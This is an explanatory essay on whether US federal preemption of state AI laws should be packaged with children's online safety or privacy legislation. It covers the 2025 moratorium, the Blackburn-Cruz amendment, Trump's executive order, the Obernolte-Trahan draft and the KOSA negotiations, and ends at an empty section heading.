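# Should federal AI preemption be packaged with privacy or children's online safety laws?

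## What preemption is and who wants one national rule

In the United States, both Congress and the states can regulate artificial intelligence. Congress has passed no general AI law, but California, Colorado and Utah have passed broad ones, and many other states have narrower laws on matters such as deepfakes and disclosure. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried to stop states from regulating AI through federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. They have not had enough votes in Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and President Trump turned to an executive order that December.

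One proposal would combine the block on state AI laws with a federal law that many legislators want anyway, on either children's online safety or data privacy. Whether that is a good bargain depends on which state laws it would override and what federal rules would replace them. Both depend on how Congress writes the preemption clause.

### How a federal law displaces a state law

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for legislators, distinguishes two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute names the state laws it displaces. It is implied when a court infers the same result from the statute's structure and purpose, for example because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law obstructs a federal goal. A statute with an express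 clause can also preempt state law by implication. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules blocked certain state lawsuits that the statute's preemption clause did not reach.

Five terms recur in the AI debate:

- A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed. California used authority that the Clean Air Act preserved for it to adopt stricter vehicle-emission rules than the national ones.
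- A ceiling is a federal standard that states may not exceed. Under the SECURE Data Act, the House Republican privacy bill of April 2026, Maryland could not keep its stricter limits on data collection.
- A moratorium is a ban on enforcing state laws for a fixed period, with or without federal rules in their place. The House passed one of ten years for AI in May 2025.
- Field preemption occurs when federal law occupies a whole area and leaves states no room even to supplement it. Nuclear safety is such a field.
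- Subject-matter preemption reaches only the topics that the federal law itself regulates. The American Privacy Rights Act, a failed bipartisan bill of 2024, would have displaced state privacy rules only where its own provisions covered the same ground.

Legislators can also add a carve-out, a clause that exempts some kinds of state law from preemption.

Small differences in wording move a bill from one of these categories to another. In *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) urged Congress to preempt all state laws "related to" data privacy and security, not merely those "covered by" the federal act. Crenshaw, a senior vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, cited a 1993 railroad case in which the Supreme Court held that "covering" language displaces a state law only if federal rules "substantially subsume" that law's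 subject.

Suppose a state requires employers to tell job applicants when software has scored their personal data, and the federal privacy act has no rule about hiring. A "related to" clause would probably displace the state law, because that law concerns data privacy, while a "covered by" clause would probably leave it in force. Crenshaw objects that under the narrower "covered by" wording, Congress would have to copy every state's duties into the federal act to displace them all, and states could then legislate on whatever Congress had left out. Defenders of state law prefer the narrower wording for the same reason.

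Companies and states also can't be sure how courts will read a vague preemption clause. Under a canon called the presumption against preemption, courts do not read a federal law as displacing the states' traditional powers unless Congress clearly meant it to. The Congressional Research Service found that the Supreme Court applies this presumption inconsistently, and that in 2016 the Court suggested it does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Lower courts have disagreed about this since.

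### The ten-year moratorium of May 2025

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released their moratorium on 11 May 2025 as part of a budget bill, and the committee approved it three days later, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the text of the moratorium, which the advocacy group opposed. The text barred states and localities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score,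 classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. A bank's statistical credit score would fit this definition.

The House exempted laws that carry criminal penalties and laws whose main purpose and effect is to promote the use of AI. It also tried to exempt general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, but the drafters joined the conditions with "and". Read literally, a general consumer-protection law that came within the ban would have survived only if its primary purpose was also to promote AI. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the free-market R Street Institute, said courts might resolve such ambiguities in the states' favour and confine the ban to laws aimed directly at AI. It relied on the presumption against preemption, but lower courts disagree about how much force that presumption has when a statute expressly preempts state law.

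According to the Transparency Coalition, the state laws at risk included rules on biased hiring software, automated decisions in health care and insurance, and deepfakes in political campaigns, though the criminal exemption would have saved some deepfake laws. AI preemption can also limit state privacy laws without mentioning privacy. An IAPP analysis found that the moratorium would have suspended the automated-decision provisions in those laws while leaving the rest in force.

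Critics mainly objected that Congress offered nothing in exchange. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, pointed out that the moratorium came with no minimum standards, no oversight and no safeguards for the public. She was right, as the section contained only the ban, its definitions and $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise federal information systems with commercial AI.

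Supporters wanted the pause to give Congress time to legislate. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called it a stopgap and told a committee hearing that Congress had a "limited amount of legislative runway" before the states got "too far ahead", according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*. But the clause did not require Congress to legislate, and the states would have lost their powers for ten years whether or not it did.

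### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

A year later, on 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a different kind of bill, the Great American AI Act. It was a discussion draft, a text for comment before formal introduction. Obernolte had tried for months to recruit a Democratic partner, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act.

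The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how companies deploy, offer and use AI, and enforce laws of general application. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the main federal duties the draft would impose in exchange. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in property damage. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day. These developers would also have to report safety incidents and hire federally licensed outside auditors. State attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal government.

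The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains how the draft would affect state laws. The draft would "federalize" the safety laws for the most advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with similar federal duties. It would preempt California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. It would also preempt part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content, for which federal officials would write voluntary standards instead. State laws on consumer privacy, civil rights and child sexual abuse material would survive. Roll Call noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

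The draft would preempt state AI rules in exchange for federal ones. Its sponsors did not tie it to a privacy law or to the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a Senate bill that would make platforms take reasonable steps to prevent stated harms to minors. Most state laws on children and privacy would remain in force because they govern products in use, but the line between use and development is less clear than it looks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a chatbot law. A state could probably regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but a law that forces changes in how the company trains or tests the model before release might count as regulating development.

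The narrower clause did not end the opposition. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into a federal ceiling. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026). The signatories complained that no federal framework would replace the state protections (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). That complaint is fair for California's training-data law as it applies to smaller developers, but wrong for the frontier safety laws, which the draft largely copies.

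Objections also came from the other direction. The White House had been sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### The business case for one standard

Supporters of a single national rule argue that without one, a company selling in every state must learn and follow dozens of different laws, which small companies can least afford to do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), joined by state and local chambers from across the country, made this argument about AI in a letter of 9 June 2025 backing the ten-year moratorium. The Chamber wrote that state and local lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and that even states that passed none would be affected because companies would build one national product to comply with the other states' laws. Americans for Prosperity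 (2026), a conservative advocacy group, added that large firms may absorb the costs of compliance while new entrants cannot. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which opposes preemption, accepted that it would in principle give developers consistent rules and cheaper compliance.

Crenshaw made the same case for privacy, and it also applies to children's safety, where a platform can face different age and design rules in each state. He praised the SECURE Data Act for requiring consent before companies process the data of anyone under sixteen. Neither he nor the 2025 letter gave a cost estimate for children's safety laws.

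The Chamber does give figures for AI and privacy, but they don't fully support its argument. The largest comes from Crenshaw, who said a patchwork of privacy laws could cost the economy $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. He took this from a January 2022 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which compared a patchwork across all fifty states with a single federal law. Crenshaw counted only 20 states that had adopted what he calls the "Consensus Privacy Approach", and he stressed how much their laws have in common. The $1 trillion estimate is therefore based on many more privacy laws than the country has, and it does not measure the cost of AI laws.

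His estimate for California is better grounded, since it rests on an economic assessment prepared for the state's privacy regulator. The estimate is $4.8 billion over ten years for new rules on cybersecurity, risk assessments and automated decisions, with annual costs of $16,377 for a small business. But this is the cost of complying with California's rules, not the cost of rules differing between states. A federal law with the same requirements would cost California's businesses about as much, so they would save money mainly if the federal law required less.

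The Chamber reported from its own surveys that 65% of small businesses fear higher litigation and compliance costs from other states' privacy and AI laws, and that 25% of small business owners were avoiding AI tools over legal or compliance concerns. Both figures reflect worry rather than money spent. Its letter also cites a consultancy's forecast that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but that forecast covers AI as a whole and does not estimate the effect of state laws.

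The Chamber also mentions conflicting rules, but neither document names two state AI laws that a company cannot obey at once. The documented differences are mostly in how strict the laws are. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while legislators in New York and Illinois chose 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours satisfies all three. The strictest state therefore sets the standard companies follow nationwide. Companies have good reason to object to that, and residents of states that chose lighter rules might object too.

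Alvarez acknowledged that small firms' worries may have some basis but argued that the largest companies would gain at least as much from preemption. She added that companies complaining about the patchwork have often opposed the comprehensive federal privacy bills that would have ended it.

### The letters from state officials

State officials of both parties organised against the moratorium. In May 2025, before the House voted, 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress, calling the measure "irresponsible" and "sweeping and wholly destructive". On 3 June, 260 state legislators, at least one from every state, also wrote to Congress. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* lists 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led the effort.

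Both groups wrote again in November, when House Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defence bill. On 24 November, 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent from 43 states signed a second legislators' letter, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Those numbers add up to 280, the figure in MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025), not the 290 in MacKenzie's headline. The next day the National Association of Attorneys General sent a letter on behalf of 36 attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The association called the group bipartisan and gave no count by party, but the list includes Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee as well as California and New York.

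The legislators argued that states can respond to new harms faster than Congress, and that a freeze would stop experiments while nobody knows which rules work. They also had their own laws to defend, on consumer transparency, patients and artists. The attorneys general pointed to state laws against deepfakes, algorithmic rent-setting and spam calls, and to the dangers chatbots pose to children and older people. The legislators' letters show that resistance was not confined to one party, but they are a limited measure of opinion because the country has about 7,400 state legislators, the signers chose themselves, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which publicised both letters, campaigns against preemption.

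Some of the opponents were open to a national rule. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, wrote separately to Congress in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*. He opposed a blanket moratorium but agreed with business that differing state laws risk a costly "patchwork quilt". He thought preemption would be right in most areas if Congress wrote a robust and protective framework and let state attorneys general enforce it. Carson had also said in June 2025 that there was room to debate preempting a targeted set of state laws alongside a federal framework.

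### Three ways to build a package

That leaves room for a bargain, which Congress could structure in three ways. The first is to block state AI laws but exempt those that protect children. States would keep their existing power over children's safety, families would gain no new federal protection, and the debate would shift to which laws count as protecting children.

Congress could instead pass a children's safety law in exchange for preemption, so that platforms take on federal duties toward minors while states give up authority over AI. Whether states could still enforce their own children's laws would depend on whether the separate preemption clause in the federal children's law sets a minimum standard that they can exceed or a maximum that they can't.

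The remaining design puts AI and privacy under one federal statute. Many states already regulate automated decisions through their privacy laws, so a single statute could settle the rules for both. It also puts more state law at risk of preemption, because a "related to" clause covering both subjects would reach state privacy laws that have nothing to do with AI.

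## Exempting child safety from preemption

The mildest way to package preemption with children's online safety is to exempt state child-safety laws from it. Republicans have written such an exemption three times, in a June 2025 Senate amendment, President Trump's executive order that December, and the White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress.

### A law about both children and AI

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, are the hardest to classify. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and most voice assistants.

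It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. These duties cover all users. Only if the operator knows a user is a minor must the chatbot remind that user to take a break at least every three hours and the operator take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

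Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, after the Senate rejected the moratorium, but the earlier proposals would have covered future laws too. More state laws are now at stake. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 14 states that enacted companion-chatbot or similar laws in 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control.

The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 had no exemption for child safety. SB 243 regulates only AI, carries no criminal penalties and does not promote AI, so it would not have qualified for any of the House's exemptions, and California could not have enforced it. It is less certain whether individuals could still have sued under SB 243, because the House text barred enforcement by states and localities and did not mention private lawsuits.

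### The Blackburn-Cruz amendment

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wrote the Senate's version of the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the lead Republican sponsor of KOSA, opposed it. She wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops companies from using AI to imitate musicians' voices without permission. On 29 June 2025 she and Cruz agreed on an amendment.

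The proposal cut the moratorium from ten years to five but kept Cruz's link to federal broadband money, which had helped the provision qualify for a budget bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, states would have had to observe the pause only if they wanted a share of $500 million in new money for AI. That money would have come through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42 billion fund for extending internet access. By that account, California could have kept SB 243 by declining the new money.

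Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, doubted that states could freely decline the AI money. In the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she argued that the Commerce Secretary could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state also took that money. Cruz's side of the committee had called the programme optional in the committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, released before the amendment.

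The exemption protected any "generally applicable law or regulation", such as laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also protected common law, the rules that judges develop through their decisions. However, the law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, in order to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purpose.

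### Whether the burden condition cancelled the exemption

Cantwell argued that the condition cancelled the exemptions on the list. A law against harmful recommendation algorithms necessarily burdens those algorithms, and a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves applies only to AI, so companies could call almost any such law an undue or disproportionate burden. She expected them to use the same argument against lawsuits by states, school districts and parents over social media companies' harm to children. Her examples of threatened bills included a New York proposal to make chatbots provide a suicide hotline number when users mention self-harm, similar to what SB 243 now requires.

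Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, reached a similar view in *The AI Moratorium* based on the amendment's grammar. They noted that a comma separates the burden condition from the list before it, which suggests that the condition applies to every item and not just the last one, common law. They added that common law is so general that it would rarely burden AI disproportionately, whereas the ELVIS Act probably would, since AI companies bear nearly all of its effect. They concluded that the amendment would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Companies could probably also have sued to stop a state from enforcing a law, so even a law that qualified might have spent years in court.

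Cantwell went further and said states and families would have to prove that a law imposed no such burden. The clause did not specify who had to prove it.

Supporters replied that the amendment clarified an existing protection. The day before the deal, Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that "any law of general applicability is not covered" by the moratorium, and that this plainly saved the ELVIS Act. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, disagreed and said the broad definitions still put the law at risk. R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the new list as a few examples of laws that were already exempt. It denied that the burden condition was a loophole and predicted the opposite problem, that states would disguise AI rules as general laws. It did not otherwise explain what the condition meant.

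The supporters' reading would not have helped SB 243 much either. If the exemption covered only general laws, a law written solely for AI chatbots fell outside it, however light its burden. California would have needed a court to treat "child online safety" as a protected category in its own right, and would then have had to defend the law under the burden condition. A break reminder every three hours is hardly an undue burden, but a company could still call it disproportionate because the law applies only to AI companies. The duties that protect adults would have been even harder to defend as child safety.

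### Blackburn's withdrawal and the 99-1 vote

Blackburn said when the deal was announced that she was pleased it would exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals" (Axios, 2025). She withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours later (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). Critics had focused on the burden condition. Blackburn now said the provision could let large technology companies continue to exploit children. She also said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework (Axios, 2025).

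Blackburn was asking for federal protections before preemption, rather than rejecting preemption altogether. An exemption alone could not provide those protections. A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, Blackburn (2025) added a third condition, the NO FAKES Act, which would target unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Cruz suggested approving it by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios (2025). The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

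The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after the deal failed. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, another supporter of a moratorium, called the final text "simply not workable", according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). The night before the vote, Blackburn and three other Republicans had publicly opposed the provision, just enough to remove it if every Democrat joined them. Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the deal's collapse and told the Senate that it "would have passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, though no vote tested that claim.

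Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that Blackburn's withdrawal had also stopped what momentum remained for KOSA, the bill she wanted most, and had damaged trust with both the Senate and the House.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. As Pfefferkorn (2025) wrote for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, it "cannot require or forbid states to do anything". To stop California from enforcing SB 243, the administration would have to win in court under the Constitution or an existing federal law, or persuade California to give up the law in exchange for money.

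*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) uses both lawsuits and funding conditions against state AI laws. Section 3 of the order told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. Under section 5, states with listed laws would lose access to remaining BEAD money not meant for building networks, as far as federal law allows. Agencies would also consider whether they could withhold other grants from states that refuse to suspend such laws.

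SB 243 could plausibly end up on Commerce's list, which must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 243 requires several disclosures, and its suicide protocol could stop a chatbot from giving accurate but dangerous information.

The child-safety carve-out appears in section 8, which told two presidential advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for preempting state AI laws. The recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" child safety protections, data centres or states' own use of AI. As written, the carve-out restricts only what the advisers may recommend to Congress. Sections 3, 4 and 5 have no such limit, so the task force could sue over a child-safety law, and Commerce could put one on its list.

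Pfefferkorn agreed that the text limits only the recommendation but predicted that agencies would apply the carve-out to the rest of the order. She argued that suing a state over a law that protects children would look terrible, and that a small staff would go after broad AI laws like Colorado's first. She expected the administration to leave chatbot laws alone. NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, warned in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* that states could still face lawsuits and lose hundreds of millions of dollars. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had promised, "Kid safety, we're going to protect", according to PACT's *Trump's AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States*. The administration could change its mind, because the promise is about how it will use its discretion.

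Events up to June 2026 mostly fit Pfefferkorn's prediction. The task force's first success was against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to a commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom (WLF, 2026). The AI company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado agreed the same day to pause enforcement, so the case shows little about how a contested lawsuit would end. Commerce had still not published its list or its notice on broadband money, both due in March.

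The threat of losing money still led Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills in their 2026 session, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The administration also opposed a Utah bill that regulated how companies develop AI, even though the bill was partly meant to protect children. In February, it wrote to the Republican leader of the state's Senate against the bill, which would have made AI developers publish plans for public safety and child protection, according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026).

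### What the White House kept in March 2026

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, kept an exemption for children but changed its wording. The order had protected "State AI laws" relating to child safety. The framework recommends that Congress exempt states' "generally applicable laws protecting children", and gives the example of bans on child sexual abuse material, including material made with AI.

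The change could decide whether SB 243 survives preemption. Under the order's wording, California had a good argument that at least the law's duties toward minors counted as state AI laws relating to child safety. But SB 243 applies only to AI, which is a problem under the framework's wording, as it was under the Blackburn-Cruz amendment. A second passage in the framework would preserve states' power to enforce general laws, "including particular laws to protect children". California could argue that "particular" covers a chatbot law, but the argument is weak because the phrase describes a kind of general law.

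The framework seems to recommend more preemption than the order allowed. No state could sue over the difference, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

California would still have some defences. The White House asked Congress to preempt only AI laws that "impose undue burdens", and SB 243's duties are fairly light. The framework would also stop states from regulating AI development, but SB 243 mainly governs how operators offer chatbots to the public. California's case would be weaker if operators had to retrain the model to meet the suicide protocol.

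The White House also went beyond an exemption by asking Congress to require AI services that minors are likely to use to check ages and include features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. Those duties would overlap with SB 243's, so Congress would have to decide whether California could keep its stricter rules. In its framework, the White House warned against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation, which suggests that it would not want a federal law to include a right to sue like California's.

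## Trading preemption for the Kids Online Safety Act

KOSA would add federal protection, which an exemption for state laws cannot do. Blackburn made KOSA a condition of preemption in 2025. By June 2026 she was negotiating a trade with the White House in which Congress would preempt some state AI laws and the administration would support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age-verification requirements.

The case for the trade depends on four claims:

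1. Preemption cannot pass Congress on its own.
2. A children's safety law would bring it more votes than it costs.
3. The new federal protections would be worth more than the powers the states would lose.
4. The House and the Senate would pass the same terms.

### Preemption on its own

After the Senate's 99-1 vote, Republicans tried to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence policy bill. Congress passes it every year, so legislators often add unrelated measures to it. On 19 November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, pushed to include it. State officials of both parties wrote to Congress opposing this, and in early December Scalise conceded that the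 defence bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

House Republicans then planned to pair preemption with children's online safety bills. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had made both subjects priorities.

Preemption had to be paired with another measure to win enough votes in the Senate. The 2025 moratorium was part of a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, but the Center for American Progress expected any new attempt to fall outside that procedure and need 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats even if every Republican agreed, and some did not. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, warned in 2026 that many senators were worried about trampling on states' rights.

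The first claim is therefore right about blocking state laws with nothing offered in return. But Transformer pointed out that neither failed attempt included a meaningful federal standard. The failures show that Congress wanted something in exchange, which could have been federal rules for AI itself rather than a children's safety law. Thune and other senators tried that exchange later in 2026.

### Blackburn's talks with the White House

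Blackburn's support would have removed one of the main obstacles from 2025. She also had her own reasons to want a deal. She was running for governor of Tennessee, and Zweifel-Keegan noted in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that Trump had not endorsed anyone in the Republican primary. As governor, she might have promoted the kind of state law that her package would block.

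In early June, White House officials met three conservative groups (the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center and NCOSE) and RAINN, a nonpartisan organisation against sexual violence. The officials met separately with companies, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. People who attended told reporters that the White House wanted a package that could pass both chambers, but the administration would not say which bills it supported.

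Some reports described the block as a three-year moratorium, and others as subject-matter preemption, limited to the package's own topics. The negotiators had probably not settled the question. Blackburn's office promised only that there would be no "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", according to Zweifel-Keegan. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* then reported that White House factions disagreed over how broadly to preempt. Some reports may have confused the package with the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which has a three-year term and was released days before news of the talks.

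The two descriptions are also compatible, because one concerns how long a block lasts and the other how much it covers. A three-year moratorium on all AI laws would suspend SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law, and then let the state enforce it again. Subject-matter preemption would not affect SB 243 if the package had no chatbot rules, but could displace it permanently if the package did.

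Cruz already supported both preemption and KOSA, and in May 2026 he promised that the Senate would pass KOSA again. But he was unsure whether the two could pass together. In June he told Politico that his committee would take up legislation with "a real chance of passing into law", and that his choice of bills would depend on what bipartisan agreement he could reach.

Cruz and Blackburn met Trump at the White House on 20 July, and Trump did not endorse the package. Politico's anonymous sources said Cruz was wary of its chances in the Senate, but Punchbowl News later reported that he would back Blackburn's framework (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). Duball thought Cruz would probably need the administration's approval before he could confidently bring it to his committee. In mid-September Trump still opposed regulating AI, according to Roll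 Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### Votes gained and lost

The Senate passed KOSA 91 to 3 in 2024 as part of a larger bill, which did not pass the House. Supporters of the trade could reasonably hope that some of those 91 senators would accept limits on state AI laws to get KOSA enacted.

The same vote also weakens their position. A senator who likes KOSA and dislikes preemption can vote for KOSA alone, and the Senate has already shown that KOSA can pass there without preemption. The trade helps such a senator only if it also gets KOSA through the House and signed by the president. Blackburn said in June that the White House had signalled support for KOSA's duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms from their design. If the administration had persuaded House Republicans to accept that duty, it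 would have given KOSA's sponsors something they could not get by themselves.

Children's groups that supported KOSA did not also support preemption. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had worked with Blackburn and Cruz for years on national protections, opposed their 2025 amendment and said it would undermine those efforts. In 2026, Axios reported that children's safety groups were again uncomfortable with preempting state laws. The 2026 deal should have been easier for them to accept because it offered federal protections that the 2025 amendment lacked, but they would still have had to give up state laws already in force.

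Conservatives who campaign on family issues were more open to a bargain, but with conditions. *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Miller, 2026), published in the conservative Daily Signal, argued that Congress must earn broad preemption by passing a list of federal protections. The White House evidently thought it needed these conservatives, because it consulted conservative groups before committing to any of the bills.

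Free-speech advocates objected to the child-safety half of the deal. Loesel (2026), a policy analyst at the free-market James Madison Institute, regarded many state AI rules as onerous and understood why the administration was tempted, but called preemption on these terms a "Pyrrhic victory" that would sacrifice Americans' freedom to speak online, and urged the White House to reject the deal. Critics usually argue that a platform with a duty to prevent harm to minors will remove lawful posts to avoid legal trouble, and that age checks make adults identify themselves before they can read or speak. KOSA's supporters reply that the duty concerns design features such as endless scrolling rather than what users say. That reply is weaker for recommendation algorithms, because they choose which posts people see.

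Privacy and digital-rights groups objected to the preemption side of the trade. The Center for Democracy and Technology argued that the Senate's AI and children's safety package would not justify preempting state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

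Even some supporters of preemption disliked the combination. *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, called the removal of the ten-year moratorium a mistake and welcomed the White House's preemption plan. But it warned that pairing preemption with the children's and deepfake bills could "sabotage" the debate on each.

Nobody published a count of likely votes, so the second claim is hard to test directly. Cruz's reported doubts are probably the best evidence against it, because he wanted both preemption and KOSA and knew the Senate well. The basic argument for a trade also leaves out other parts of the package. A legislator who wanted KOSA would have to accept the NO FAKES Act and age verification too, and might object to either.

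### Federal protections and state powers

How much families would gain depends heavily on which version of KOSA Congress passed. The Senate's version has a duty of care that would require companies to make their products safer, including features such as endless scrolling and recommendations. The House's version, which is part of a package of children's online safety bills called the KIDS Act, has no duty of care. It emphasises parental controls, so much more would depend on whether parents use them. Blackburn said that without the duty, technology companies would "maintain the status quo".

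The two chambers also started from different positions on state law. Senate KOSA, as introduced in May 2025, sets a floor, displacing state laws only where they conflict with it. The House Republican version, introduced in December 2025, would have displaced state laws that relate to its provisions, which is much closer to a ceiling. When Guthrie's staff began negotiating with House Democrats in June 2026, the two sides were far apart on preemption, parental control and the privacy risks of age checks, according to Zweifel-Keegan.

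If Congress combined AI preemption with the Senate's clause, states would lose some of their AI laws but keep their social media laws mostly intact. With a clause like the House Republicans' first one, states could lose laws of both kinds, and children in states with strong child safety laws might end up less protected than before.

Even the Senate version would not directly replace the laws that states would give up. KOSA mainly covers social media, games, messaging and video streaming, and a companion chatbot that one person uses alone may not count as a platform under it. SB 243 also lets an injured person sue, whereas the 2025 Senate text leaves enforcement of the duty of care to the Federal Trade Commission. Congress could close part of this gap with a separate chatbot law. Cruz had introduced one, the CHATBOT Act, with two Democrats and another Republican.

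The third claim is strongest for children in states with no chatbot law or social media duty to lose, who would gain the protection of a federal duty of care. Children in California would gain the same protection but might lose SB 243. If preemption were narrow and Congress passed the Senate's KOSA, children nationwide could plausibly be better off overall. The House's KOSA with broad preemption would be much harder to defend this way.

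### Different bills in the House and Senate

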